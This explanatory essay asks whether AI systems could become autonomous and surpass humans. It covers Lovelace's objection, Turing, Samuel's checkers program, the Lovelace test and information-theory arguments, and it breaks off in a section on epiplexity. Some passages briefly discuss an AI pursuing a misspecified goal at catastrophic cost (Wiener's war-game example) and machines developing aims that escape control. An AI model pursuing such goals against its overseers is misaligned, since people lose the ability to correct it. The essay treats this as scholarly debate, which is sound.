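# Could AI systems become autonomous and surpass human intelligence?

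## What is claimed, and what is denied?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. People inside and outside the field have disagreed since its first decades about how far it can go. One side holds that AI systems could become autonomous and far surpass human intelligence. The other finds this highly implausible, arguing that people put into a machine whatever mind it shows.

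The classic text of the forecast is a 1965 paper by Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the paper was about what Good named the ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his estimate that such a machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

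Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist who had written a draughts program that improved with practice, had already answered this claim in *Science* in September 1960. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He was restating Lovelace's objection, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes the passage from *Science*.

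Samuel and Good each made more than one claim. Samuel denied both that machines have a will and that they produce anything new, and he could be right about the first but wrong about the second. Good wrote about machines surpassing people, but he added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it, which is a worry about the machine's aims rather than its intelligence.

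### Four claims that can come apart

The dispute runs together at least four things that someone might believe about machines:

- A machine can produce results that its makers did not know.
- A machine can work toward a goal without continuous supervision.
- A machine can set its own goals.
- A machine can exceed people in general, and not only in one skill.

The word "autonomy" can mean either working unsupervised or setting goals, and this ambiguity causes much confusion. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) distinguishes weak from strong autonomy. Weak autonomy is choosing how to pursue a goal set by someone else, and acting on that choice without continuous outside control. Strong autonomy is setting one's own goals and values, and revising them when necessary. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant, for whom autonomy meant giving oneself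 the law, mean strong autonomy. Roboticists usually mean weak autonomy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2021) notes that this kind is a matter of degree, since a system can be more or less independent of human control.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses an older three-step scale of autonomy. A system at the bottom achieves the objectives it is given, and one in the middle also adapts to changes in its surroundings. Only a system at the top, which develops its own objectives, has strong autonomy.

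Sub-goals are a borderline case. A machine told to book a trip may decide to find a cheap flight first, though nobody told it to do that. Samuel called such sub-goals "subsidiary intentions" and counted them as the programmer's, since they derive from the programmer's intentions. By the definitions above, he was right to distinguish them from the machine's own goals, because choosing a sub-goal to serve someone else's goal is still weak autonomy. Strong autonomy requires that the machine can change the goal it was given or the standard by which it judges success.

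The claim that AI could surpass people also needs definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is usually defined as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, as an intellect that far outperforms human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller's *AI as IA*, 2025). Adewumi and colleagues set AGI at about average human performance and, unlike Bostrom, include autonomous self-improvement in their definition of superintelligence. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026), the physicist Max Tegmark says a cluster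 of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count. Outdoing the best individual at each task is a much lower bar than outdoing everyone together, so two people who both predict "superintelligence" may be predicting quite different machines.

None of the four claims involves consciousness. Bostrom explicitly leaves open in his definition whether a superintelligence would have any experiences, and Yamada defines even strong autonomy by what a system does. Someone who is certain that no computer will ever feel anything can therefore accept all four without contradiction.

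Superior ability, having aims of one's own and working without supervision do not always occur together. A chess engine can beat any living player, finds moves that its programmers could not have found and needs no supervision during a game. But it has no aims of its own, did not choose to play chess and cannot do anything else. Erler and Müller classify such systems as narrow superintelligences. Their examples include Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. A dog has aims, some of which conflict with its owner's, but it is not more intelligent than people. A thermostat runs for years without supervision, but its maker could have specified everything it does in advance. A toddler has plenty of aims but is not safe alone in a kitchen.

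These claims are not fully independent. A machine that surpassed people in general would also surpass them at discovery, so it would have to produce results its makers did not know. But a machine could produce such results without surpassing people in general, and neither achievement requires goals of its own. One can at least describe a machine that answers every question better than any person could but does nothing between questions.

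### How plausible is "plausible"?

Each claim can also be more or less strongly meant. A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. It is likely with present methods if the techniques engineers already have would probably lead to it with more effort and money. It is likely soon if it will probably happen within some stated period, such as ten years. (The last does not strictly depend on present methods, since someone might invent better ones.)

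Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. His mistake about the date has no bearing on whether such a machine is physically possible, and little bearing on whether today's methods, which he did not have, will produce one.

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), the philosopher Luciano Floridi grants that "true AI", his term for AI as films portray it, is logically possible, but calls it "utterly implausible". He complains that believers confuse two grades of possibility, both expressed by "could". An earthquake could happen in Japan, which is a reason to prepare. You could also be the first immortal human, in the sense that this involves no contradiction, but that is no reason to live as though you were. Floridi thinks ultraintelligence is possible only in this second sense. He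 also compares it to Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that doesn't justify believing in it.

Floridi is right that a bare "could" establishes almost nothing, so anyone who wants to be taken seriously about superintelligence has to argue for one of the higher grades of possibility. But he concludes more than his reasons support. He compares true AI to a calculation that would outlast the universe, which suggests a physical barrier, and says that, to the best of our knowledge, the answer is never. His reasons are that we have no idea how to begin engineering such a thing and that we understand our own brains very poorly. These are reasons not to expect true AI from present methods, but they are weak evidence about what the laws of nature allow, and engineers have sometimes built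 things before anyone had a good theory of them.

Floridi published the article shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but he had already used the phrase "utterly implausible" in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay. He kept the same verdict even though AI methods had changed a great deal in between. Perhaps he sees an obstacle so deep that no change of method could remove it, or perhaps his verdict never depended much on the methods. To his credit, he says he would be moved by evidence from current or foreseeable computer science that ultraintelligence is even remotely plausible.

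Other sceptics make a stronger claim. According to an endorsement printed with *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith show that machine rule is "mathematically impossible" and not merely improbable. William Rapaport, replying in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks they establish only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. If he is right, what sounds like a claim that machine rule is a logical contradiction is really a claim about present methods, and a new technique could overturn it.

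### How developers build a current system

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is an arithmetic formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter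 the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens the network predicts well, which requires it to capture grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else that makes one continuation more likely than another.

People supply the text, the layout of the network, the penalty and the computers, but not the weights, which nobody could write by hand. Müller observes that in machine learning generally, the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data a system has used. People also supply things they never meant to, since human bias, prejudice and deception can enter through the data, as Adewumi and colleagues note.

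A pretrained model continues text, which does not necessarily make it useful. Developers usually train it further on example answers that people have written or approved, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training program adjusts it toward those that score well. For example, the model might produce several solutions to one programming problem. A scorer grades them, and the training program changes the model's weights to make solutions like the better ones more probable. The scorer is sometimes a second network that imitates human ratings. For mathematics and code, it can be a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests.

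Here people supply the problems and the standard of success, but the model produces the attempts. The amount of human material in such systems varies widely. Floridi contrasts AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, with its successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo drew on a database of around 30 million moves as well as games against itself, while AlphaZero was given only the rules.

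When someone asks the finished model a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of this random sampling, the same question can get different answers. Many recent models use the same procedure to produce a long stretch of working before the answer. The person supplies the question, and the developer usually adds standing instructions that the person does not see, but nobody chooses the exact words of the answer. The weights normally stay the same throughout, so the model does not learn from the conversation in any lasting way.

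Ordinary software turns a model into a system. When the model's output contains a command to search the web or run a piece of code, a surrounding program carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. A system that works through tasks in this way is an agent. Nearly all the weak autonomy in current AI depends on this loop, since a model without it can only return text. People write the loop, decide which tools and accounts it can reach, and give it the task. They don't have to choose the steps, and during a long run they may never look at most of them.

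### Who holds which position now

The most prominent disagreement in 2026 is about AI surpassing humans in general ability, and mostly about when it will happen. In August, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both say the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, has arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is in its "foothills". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls such talk speculative and made up. All four have money at stake, so their claims are weak evidence either way.

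Among people with less commercial interest in AI, Tegmark told CBS News that we are close to being outsmarted, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that superintelligence is one to ten years away. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match humans comprehensively. According to The Week, the scientist Gary Marcus doubts that any singularity will come this decade. Most of this disagreement is about timing, and none of these sceptics claims in these statements that AI cannot surpass human intelligence. Bostrom is somewhere in the middle. He sees early signs of AI improving itself, but compares working with current systems to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

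Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. They argue that the two can't be ranked on a single scale, and that AI that vastly exceeds us at some tasks is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a serious objection to talk of machines "catching up", but a weaker one to Bostrom's definition, which requires only a comparison within each domain and not a common scale.

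People divide differently over strong autonomy. According to a critical article in Mind Matters, *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs will develop goals and desires of their own, if they have not already. Floridi rejects any such prospect. He accepts that machines act successfully in the world and beat us at more and more tasks, but he thinks they do it with no intelligence at all.

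Samuel's denial that anything new can come out of a machine still has defenders too. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, argues that a computer does only "whatever we know how to order it to do", however impressive its feats have become.

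## Can anything come out of a machine that people did not put in?

Ada Lovelace's objection began as a warning against hype. In 1843 she published an English translation of a French account of the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She added her own notes and opened the last, Note G, by observing that people tend to overrate a new thing and then, once disappointed, undervalue it. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths, and that its role was to help us make available "what we are already acquainted with".

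Lovelace allowed that a machine could produce results its makers did not know, although that last phrase, read alone, suggests otherwise. In Note F she explained that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine does, provided we know the steps. Her example was the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Their calculations disagreed even about the sign in fourteen cases, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. The engine would remove such errors. She also imagined people making up arbitrary mathematical laws and using the engine to get numbers they would never otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little practical use from this. However, she denied that the engine could come up with the method.

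### Turing's replies

A century later Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He thought her remark was fair given the machines she knew about, but that it did not rule out a machine that could originate something. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too, with the right program.

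Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he replied, and admitted that this was largely because he did his calculations hastily and got them wrong. But he also argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine which positions are winning, but you can know the rules perfectly without knowing which positions those are.

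Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered Lovelace's point about originality with one about surprise, which she never mentioned. A rainbow can surprise you without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise you at all. A toddler isn't original just because his mother can't predict what he will do next. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Turing said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led it to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated. Delacroix objects that this makes originality depend on what the audience failed to foresee.

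She is right that surprise and originality are different. In her account, originating something involves trying to challenge inherited norms while remaining intelligible to the people who share them. She applies this to move 37, which AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. She grants that the move overturned strategic assumptions that experts widely shared, but denies that AlphaGo originated anything. She argues that the move was just one of those the rules permit, so the program only made available what experts were already acquainted with. In her view, it was the experts who originated something, when they saw what the move implied.

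This seems to repeat the mistake Turing warned about. By Delacroix's own figure, the search space in Go is something like 10¹⁷⁰, and a person who knows the rules does not thereby know the good moves. Her friend's theorem also follows from axioms that mathematicians already knew, yet Delacroix calls it original. The main remaining difference between the friend and AlphaGo is that the friend was trying to do something new and could have questioned the rules. That difference is real, but it concerns strong autonomy and does not show that anyone put move 37 into the program.

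Later in his paper, Turing gave a better reply to Lovelace. He suggested writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind and teaching it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, so the teacher would need some language for giving orders.

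Turing thought it important that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. Someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every step. The teacher often lacks such a picture, so it is strange to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

It seems paradoxical that a machine could change its own rules by learning, because those rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules for learning stay fixed. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing because of Lovelace's objection, not because of the separate objection that mathematical logic limits what machines can do.

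### The program that beat its programmer

By 1960 the argument no longer depended on imaginary machines. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) said he thought ordinary people believed that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it", and took comfort in concluding that they could always interfere with a machine they had made. He rejected both the belief and the conclusion.

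Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was that draughts programs, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. He conceded that such a program could consider only a fixed set of factors and was clumsy at finishing a won game. But he thought it showed originality in its tactics and even in the weight it gave to each factor.

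Samuel had described a program of this kind in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It looked ahead, normally at least three moves, by generating its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backward to choose a move, assuming that it would always pick the line with the highest score and its opponent the line with the lowest. No computer could have searched every line to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second.

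Everything therefore depended on the scoring. In the version of the program that learned to generalise, a position's score was

score = piece advantage + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

where each x is a numerical measure of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each c is the weight the program gives that measure. Samuel supplied a list of 38 measures, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not supply the weights, and he did not specify whether a given measure should count for a player or against.

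The program found the weights as follows:

- It scored the current position directly, using the formula, and saved the result.
- On its next turn it looked ahead from the new position and compared the score it got that way with the saved one.
- If the new score was higher, the earlier position had probably been better than the formula indicated. Measures that had counted in the position's favour then deserved more weight, and measures that had counted against it deserved less. If the new score was lower, the reverse held.
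- It kept a running record of how well each measure agreed with these corrections, and reset the weights to match. If a measure consistently pointed the wrong way, the program reversed its sign.
- After each move it put a mark against the measure with the poorest record. A measure with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the measure at the top of that list replaced it.

This works because looking ahead makes a score more reliable, even when the formula is crude. The program could use its look-ahead scores to correct its direct ones. Samuel noted that a perfect formula would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game.

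The program also practised against itself, as two players named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated its formula as a dead end and set the formula's largest weight to zero. In an early series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 different measures, most of them twice. At least 20 measures held the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed.

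Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He had deliberately withheld standard openings and other human knowledge of how to play well.

Yet Samuel was replying to Wiener when he denied in *Science* that September that a machine produces anything new. Wiener had illustrated his fears with stories about magic, including the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and the sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop his enchanted broom. In the passage that Today in Science History quotes, Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and can do nothing "until it has been instructed as to how to proceed".

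Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Reviewing an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) said that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel preferred the older paper, in which Wiener had written that the danger from machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

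### Four meanings of "put in"

How could the man who wrote a program that outplayed him say that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in? The answer is that "put in" can mean at least four things:

- **Instructions:** a machine only carries out rules that people gave it.
- **Knowledge:** a machine's results contain nothing that people did not already know.
- **Goals:** whatever a machine works toward, people chose it.
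- **Causal origin:** everything a machine does is the effect of something people did.

Samuel was right that people supply the instructions. He wrote the rule behind every change in his program's weights, and a language model's developers write the procedure that adjusts its weights. But this claim is much weaker than it sounds, because Samuel told the program how to change its formula without telling it what the final formula should be. Similarly, a teacher who tells a student to "try things and keep what works" has given an instruction without knowing what the student will find.

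If "put in" means knowledge, Samuel's own program is a counterexample to his claim. He did not know the correct weights, so he could not have put them in, and the program used the weights it found to play better than he could. The program did depend on the human knowledge in its 38 measures. Samuel had tried and failed to score positions without the usual concepts of the game, and he had found no satisfactory way to make a program invent its own measures. But the program did more than rearrange that knowledge, because the measures did not include the weights. Samuel also described the list as redundant and incomplete, and he had come across some of the measures more or less by accident.

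A program that outplays Samuel is enough to refute the claim that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. But outplaying Samuel is not the same as outplaying everyone, and finding sixteen good weights is not a deep new idea.

On goals, by contrast, the program does not contradict Samuel's position. He fixed the piece-advantage term, and the program could not alter it. He explained that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have tried to lose its pieces and would have become better at it with practice. It had no way to consider whether winning was worthwhile. This program had no goals of its own, though one program can't show that no machine could ever have them.

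Wiener did not disagree about this as much as Samuel supposed. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want, which takes for granted that people put it there. His example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what we want for our country, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. So even if all of a machine's goals come from people, it does not follow that the machine is safe. (Wiener also worried about something closer to a will. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters, and thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.)

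The remaining question is causal origin. Without Samuel there would have been no program and no games, so in one sense he caused everything the program did. But he didn't cause the facts about draughts that determined which weights worked. Those facts entered the program through the results of play.

### People are products too

Being shaped by others does not rule out originality, because people are shaped by others and clearly do originate things. Nobody chooses their genes, their native language or their early education. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The parity reply uses this argument against the claim that a machine's achievements belong to its makers because everything in it began with them.

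Samuel anticipated this objection. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd. But many philosophers think that our actions have ordinary physical causes and that we still have wills, so they can reject both. Even if humans do have a will that no mechanism could have, Samuel would still need to explain why finding something new requires it, since his own program found good weights without one.

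A more promising answer is that people had no designer. Evolution does not intend anything, so a person's ideas can't belong to an earlier mind, whereas a machine's ideas might belong to its engineers. This is a difference, but the engineers often have no idea what their machine will find, and it is odd to credit them with a thought they never had. Parents and teachers have intentions too, and we don't give them all the credit for what a child discovers. Abramson similarly distinguishes designing a thing from creating it. A designer typically intends the thing to behave in some way they have conceived, but a creator need not, as when God creates free human beings in Genesis. Someone who believes that story already accepts that a made thing can act on its own.

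Delacroix's answer is probably the best. She accepts that history and society shape our beliefs, our norms and even the habits by which we criticise them. But people can question those norms, and can sometimes change them for everyone else. She thinks that current learning machines cannot do this, because they lack the ability to interpret a shared web of expectations. If she is right, there is an important difference between people and today's machines, but it lies in what they can do rather than where they came from. We would have to examine machines to find out whether one could acquire the ability, and pointing out that someone built them would not help.

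Another possible answer is that machines learn from people instead of learning from the world as people do. This fits a language model fairly well, at least during pretraining, but it doesn't fit Samuel's program, which learned from what happened in its own games.

The parity reply establishes only that having makers does not by itself prevent a thing from originating something. It gives no reason to think that any particular machine has done so, since machines that originate nothing, such as photocopiers, also have makers.

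### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they argued that a machine could pass Turing's test through mere trickery, and that we should ask for something harder to fake. An artificial system passes their test if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story or a proof.
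- The output is not a fluke caused by a hardware error, and the system can repeat the process that led to it.
- The system's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. BRUTUS fails the Lovelace test because they could explain exactly how they had engineered it to write the stories.

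Whether any system could pass depends on what counts as an explanation. If a general description is enough, such as that developers trained a network on a large body of text and software then drew tokens from its predictions, no current system passes, because its developers can always say that much. If the designer must explain, in terms a person could follow, why the system produced one proof and not another, large language models may well pass already, because their developers usually can't do this.

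If a complete trace of the computation also counts as an explanation, no digital computer could pass the test, because a designer with enough time and records could in principle follow every arithmetical step of any digital program, including its random choices. But that reason has little to do with creativity. If neuroscientists one day recorded every event in a poet's brain, they could explain a poem in the same way, and we would hardly conclude that the poet had originated nothing.

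The test therefore depends more on what people can explain than on the machine. An unchanged system could pass and later fail because somebody had worked out how it functions. Wiener's concern is more useful. He granted that we may be able to understand any machine we build "sooner or later", but worried that we would do so only after it had finished acting.

### The objection since ChatGPT

Language models have revived Lovelace's objection, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Against Machine Originality*, a term paper for a university philosophy course, defends the objection by arguing that machine learning still derives from structures that people provide, so ChatGPT's apparent originality is an extension of human design. This repeats the claim about causal origin, and the parity reply applies to it.

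In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It acknowledges that AI can learn from human creative work and then make new artefacts with a speed and skill that often match or exceed ours. It still holds that we should regard AI as a product of human intelligence and not as an artificial form of it. It argues that human intelligence belongs to an embodied person who has relationships, seeks the truth and bears moral responsibility, and that this is different from carrying out tasks, however well.

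It would have been awkward for the Vatican to argue only from the fact that people make machines, because the Church teaches both that God made human beings and that they are free. If you accept the Vatican's account of intelligence, you should conclude that current AI systems don't have it. But you will have learned very little about what these systems can do, because a machine might lack intelligence in the Vatican's sense and still outperform every scientist at science.

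The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make a secular argument in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They think it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated. On this account, asking a language model a question is more like using a library that can summarise and recombine its books on request than like consulting an expert.

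The comparison with print and markets is useful because talk of artificial minds easily obscures where a language model's knowledge comes from. Most of the information a language model can give about medieval farming is there because historians found it out and wrote it down. The comparison also raises questions that people have long asked about print and markets, such as who gains from them and what they leave out.

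However, a cultural technology need not be limited to what people put in, as the paper's own example of markets shows. A market price combines what thousands of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances, and it can convey something that none of them knew. A model that combines the work of thousands of researchers might do the same. Moreover, the comparison fits pretraining better than it fits reinforcement learning with a verifier. People supply the proof checker, just as Samuel supplied the rules of draughts, but when it accepts a proof that a model has found by trial and error, the model's training draws on a fact about mathematics that may not have been in anybody's writing.

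## Does information theory limit a machine to what it was given?

The claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in also has a mathematical form, which the biologist Peter Medawar called the Law of Conservation of Information. According to Reason's review of his book, *Minor Insight from a Major Figure*, the law is that no purely logical process can add to the information in the axioms, premises or observations it starts from. Medawar meant this to cover people as well as machines. LearnTheBible's *Law of Conservation of Information* quotes him denying that any "mere act of mind or computer-programmable operation" could add information. Deduction, he wrote, "merely makes explicit information that is already there".

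### Two theorems

Two theorems in information theory make this idea exact. The first uses Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is the amount of uncertainty a message removes. If someone draws a card, X, from a full pack, you need about 5.7 bits to identify it, since log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7. This is the card's entropy, written H(X). If you learn the suit, Y, your uncertainty drops by 2 bits. That reduction, averaged over the possible suits, is the mutual information I(X;Y).

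Now suppose that someone computes a third thing, Z, from Y alone, without looking at the card again. The data processing inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, Z contains no more information about X than Y does. Knowing that a card is a heart gives you 2 bits of information about it. Reducing that to "red" leaves 1 bit, and copying out "hearts" a thousand times still gives only 2. No calculation can work out the rank from the suit, even if it includes random choices. If X is the world, Y is the training data and Z is the network trained on it, then the network contains no more information about the world than the data did.

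The second theorem is about single objects and not about probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million digits from fair dice almost certainly have high complexity, because nothing much shorter than the digits themselves will reproduce them. If f is a procedure and f(x) is its output when applied to x, then

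K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the procedure, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The inequality holds because one way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and feed its output to the shortest program for f. The two programs, plus a little code to join them, have a combined length equal to the right-hand side, so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than that.

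The second theorem looks especially bad for machine discovery. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero, the game-playing program that started from only the rules, learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that the training procedure is also a short program. The trained network has tens of millions of weights, but if the random numbers used in training come from an ordinary software generator, the Kolmogorov complexity of all those weights is no more than that of the rules, the training program and the generator's starting value, plus a constant.

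### Dembski's argument about search

*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) makes the related argument that, on average, no search method does better than random guessing unless it uses information about the particular problem. William Dembski is a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design.

They measure that information in bits. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and you may open only one. Your chance of finding it is p = 1/1,024, so the problem's difficulty is log₂(1/p) = 10 bits. If a tip narrows the choice to two boxes, your chance rises to q = 1/2. The tip provided log₂(q/p) = 9 bits, and the remaining 1 bit must come from luck.

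Dembski argues in *The Conservation of Information* that a machine cannot escape this limit by finding a good search method itself, because it would then need to search for a search, which requires at least as much information as the original problem. On his account, information "can only originate from a prior information source". In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he summarises a 2025 monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information".

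The averages in these theorems cover every possible problem, including those in which the solutions already tried tell you nothing about the rest. Few problems that people care about are like that. In draughts, a position with one extra piece is usually a little better than the same position without it, so a program can improve by making small adjustments and keeping those that work, as Samuel's did.

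Dembski could reply that the regularity of draughts is a prior source of information. That seems right, but then the information came from the game and not from anything the programmer knew. Even if the information had a source, a separate argument is needed to show that the designers put it in, and the theorems do not provide one.

(Critics also dispute the use that Dembski makes of his law in biology. Devine, in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, argues that it amounts to the familiar rule that entropy cannot fall in a closed system, and the earth is not closed. Dembski thinks the two laws are different. He notes that a CD of radio noise and a CD of a Beethoven symphony can be thermodynamically equivalent, although the information on them is not.)

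Dembski applies his general outlook to AI in the essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, which argues that AGI is "inherently unattainable". He asks whether a creation can exceed its creator in more than particular tasks. Pascal's calculating machine may have been better than Pascal at some arithmetic, he writes, but nobody would say that it exceeded him in its "order of being". He also accepts that Isaac Newton surpassed his teacher Isaac Barrow, since students bring talents that their teachers did not contribute. This concession weakens his argument considerably, because a program like Samuel's also learns from something its makers did not contribute, the results of its own games.

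### A number and its factors

Both inequalities are true, and even a cleverer machine cannot get around them. But the quantity they limit is not knowledge in the ordinary sense.

Suppose I multiply two prime numbers and tell you that the product is 8,633. Only one pair of primes has that product, so your remaining uncertainty about the factors, in Shannon's sense, is zero. Kolmogorov's measure gives nearly the same answer, because a short program can find the factors by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. The program stops at 89, and the other factor is 97.

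If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can still multiply them almost instantly. By both measures nothing else has changed, because the product still determines the factors and the same short program would still find them. But the program might have to try about 10³⁰⁰ divisions. At a billion billion divisions a second, this would take about 10²⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Much faster methods exist, but no published method would let ordinary computers factor a well-chosen number of this size in any useful time. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, though much of cryptography depends on there not being one.

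If you did find the factors, you would have gained essentially nothing by either measure. Yet you would know something that perhaps nobody else knew, and anyone could check it with one multiplication. You might also be able to read messages encrypted with that number.

The two theories give this odd result because they place no limit on computing time. In effect, they describe an observer who immediately sees everything that follows from the information it has, an assumption Turing warned against when he discussed surprise. By this standard, no mathematician has ever added to human knowledge by proving a theorem from known axioms. Medawar would perhaps have agreed, since he included acts of mind in his law. But then the law applies to people as well as machines, so no one can use it to show that machines in particular originate nothing.

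### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data.

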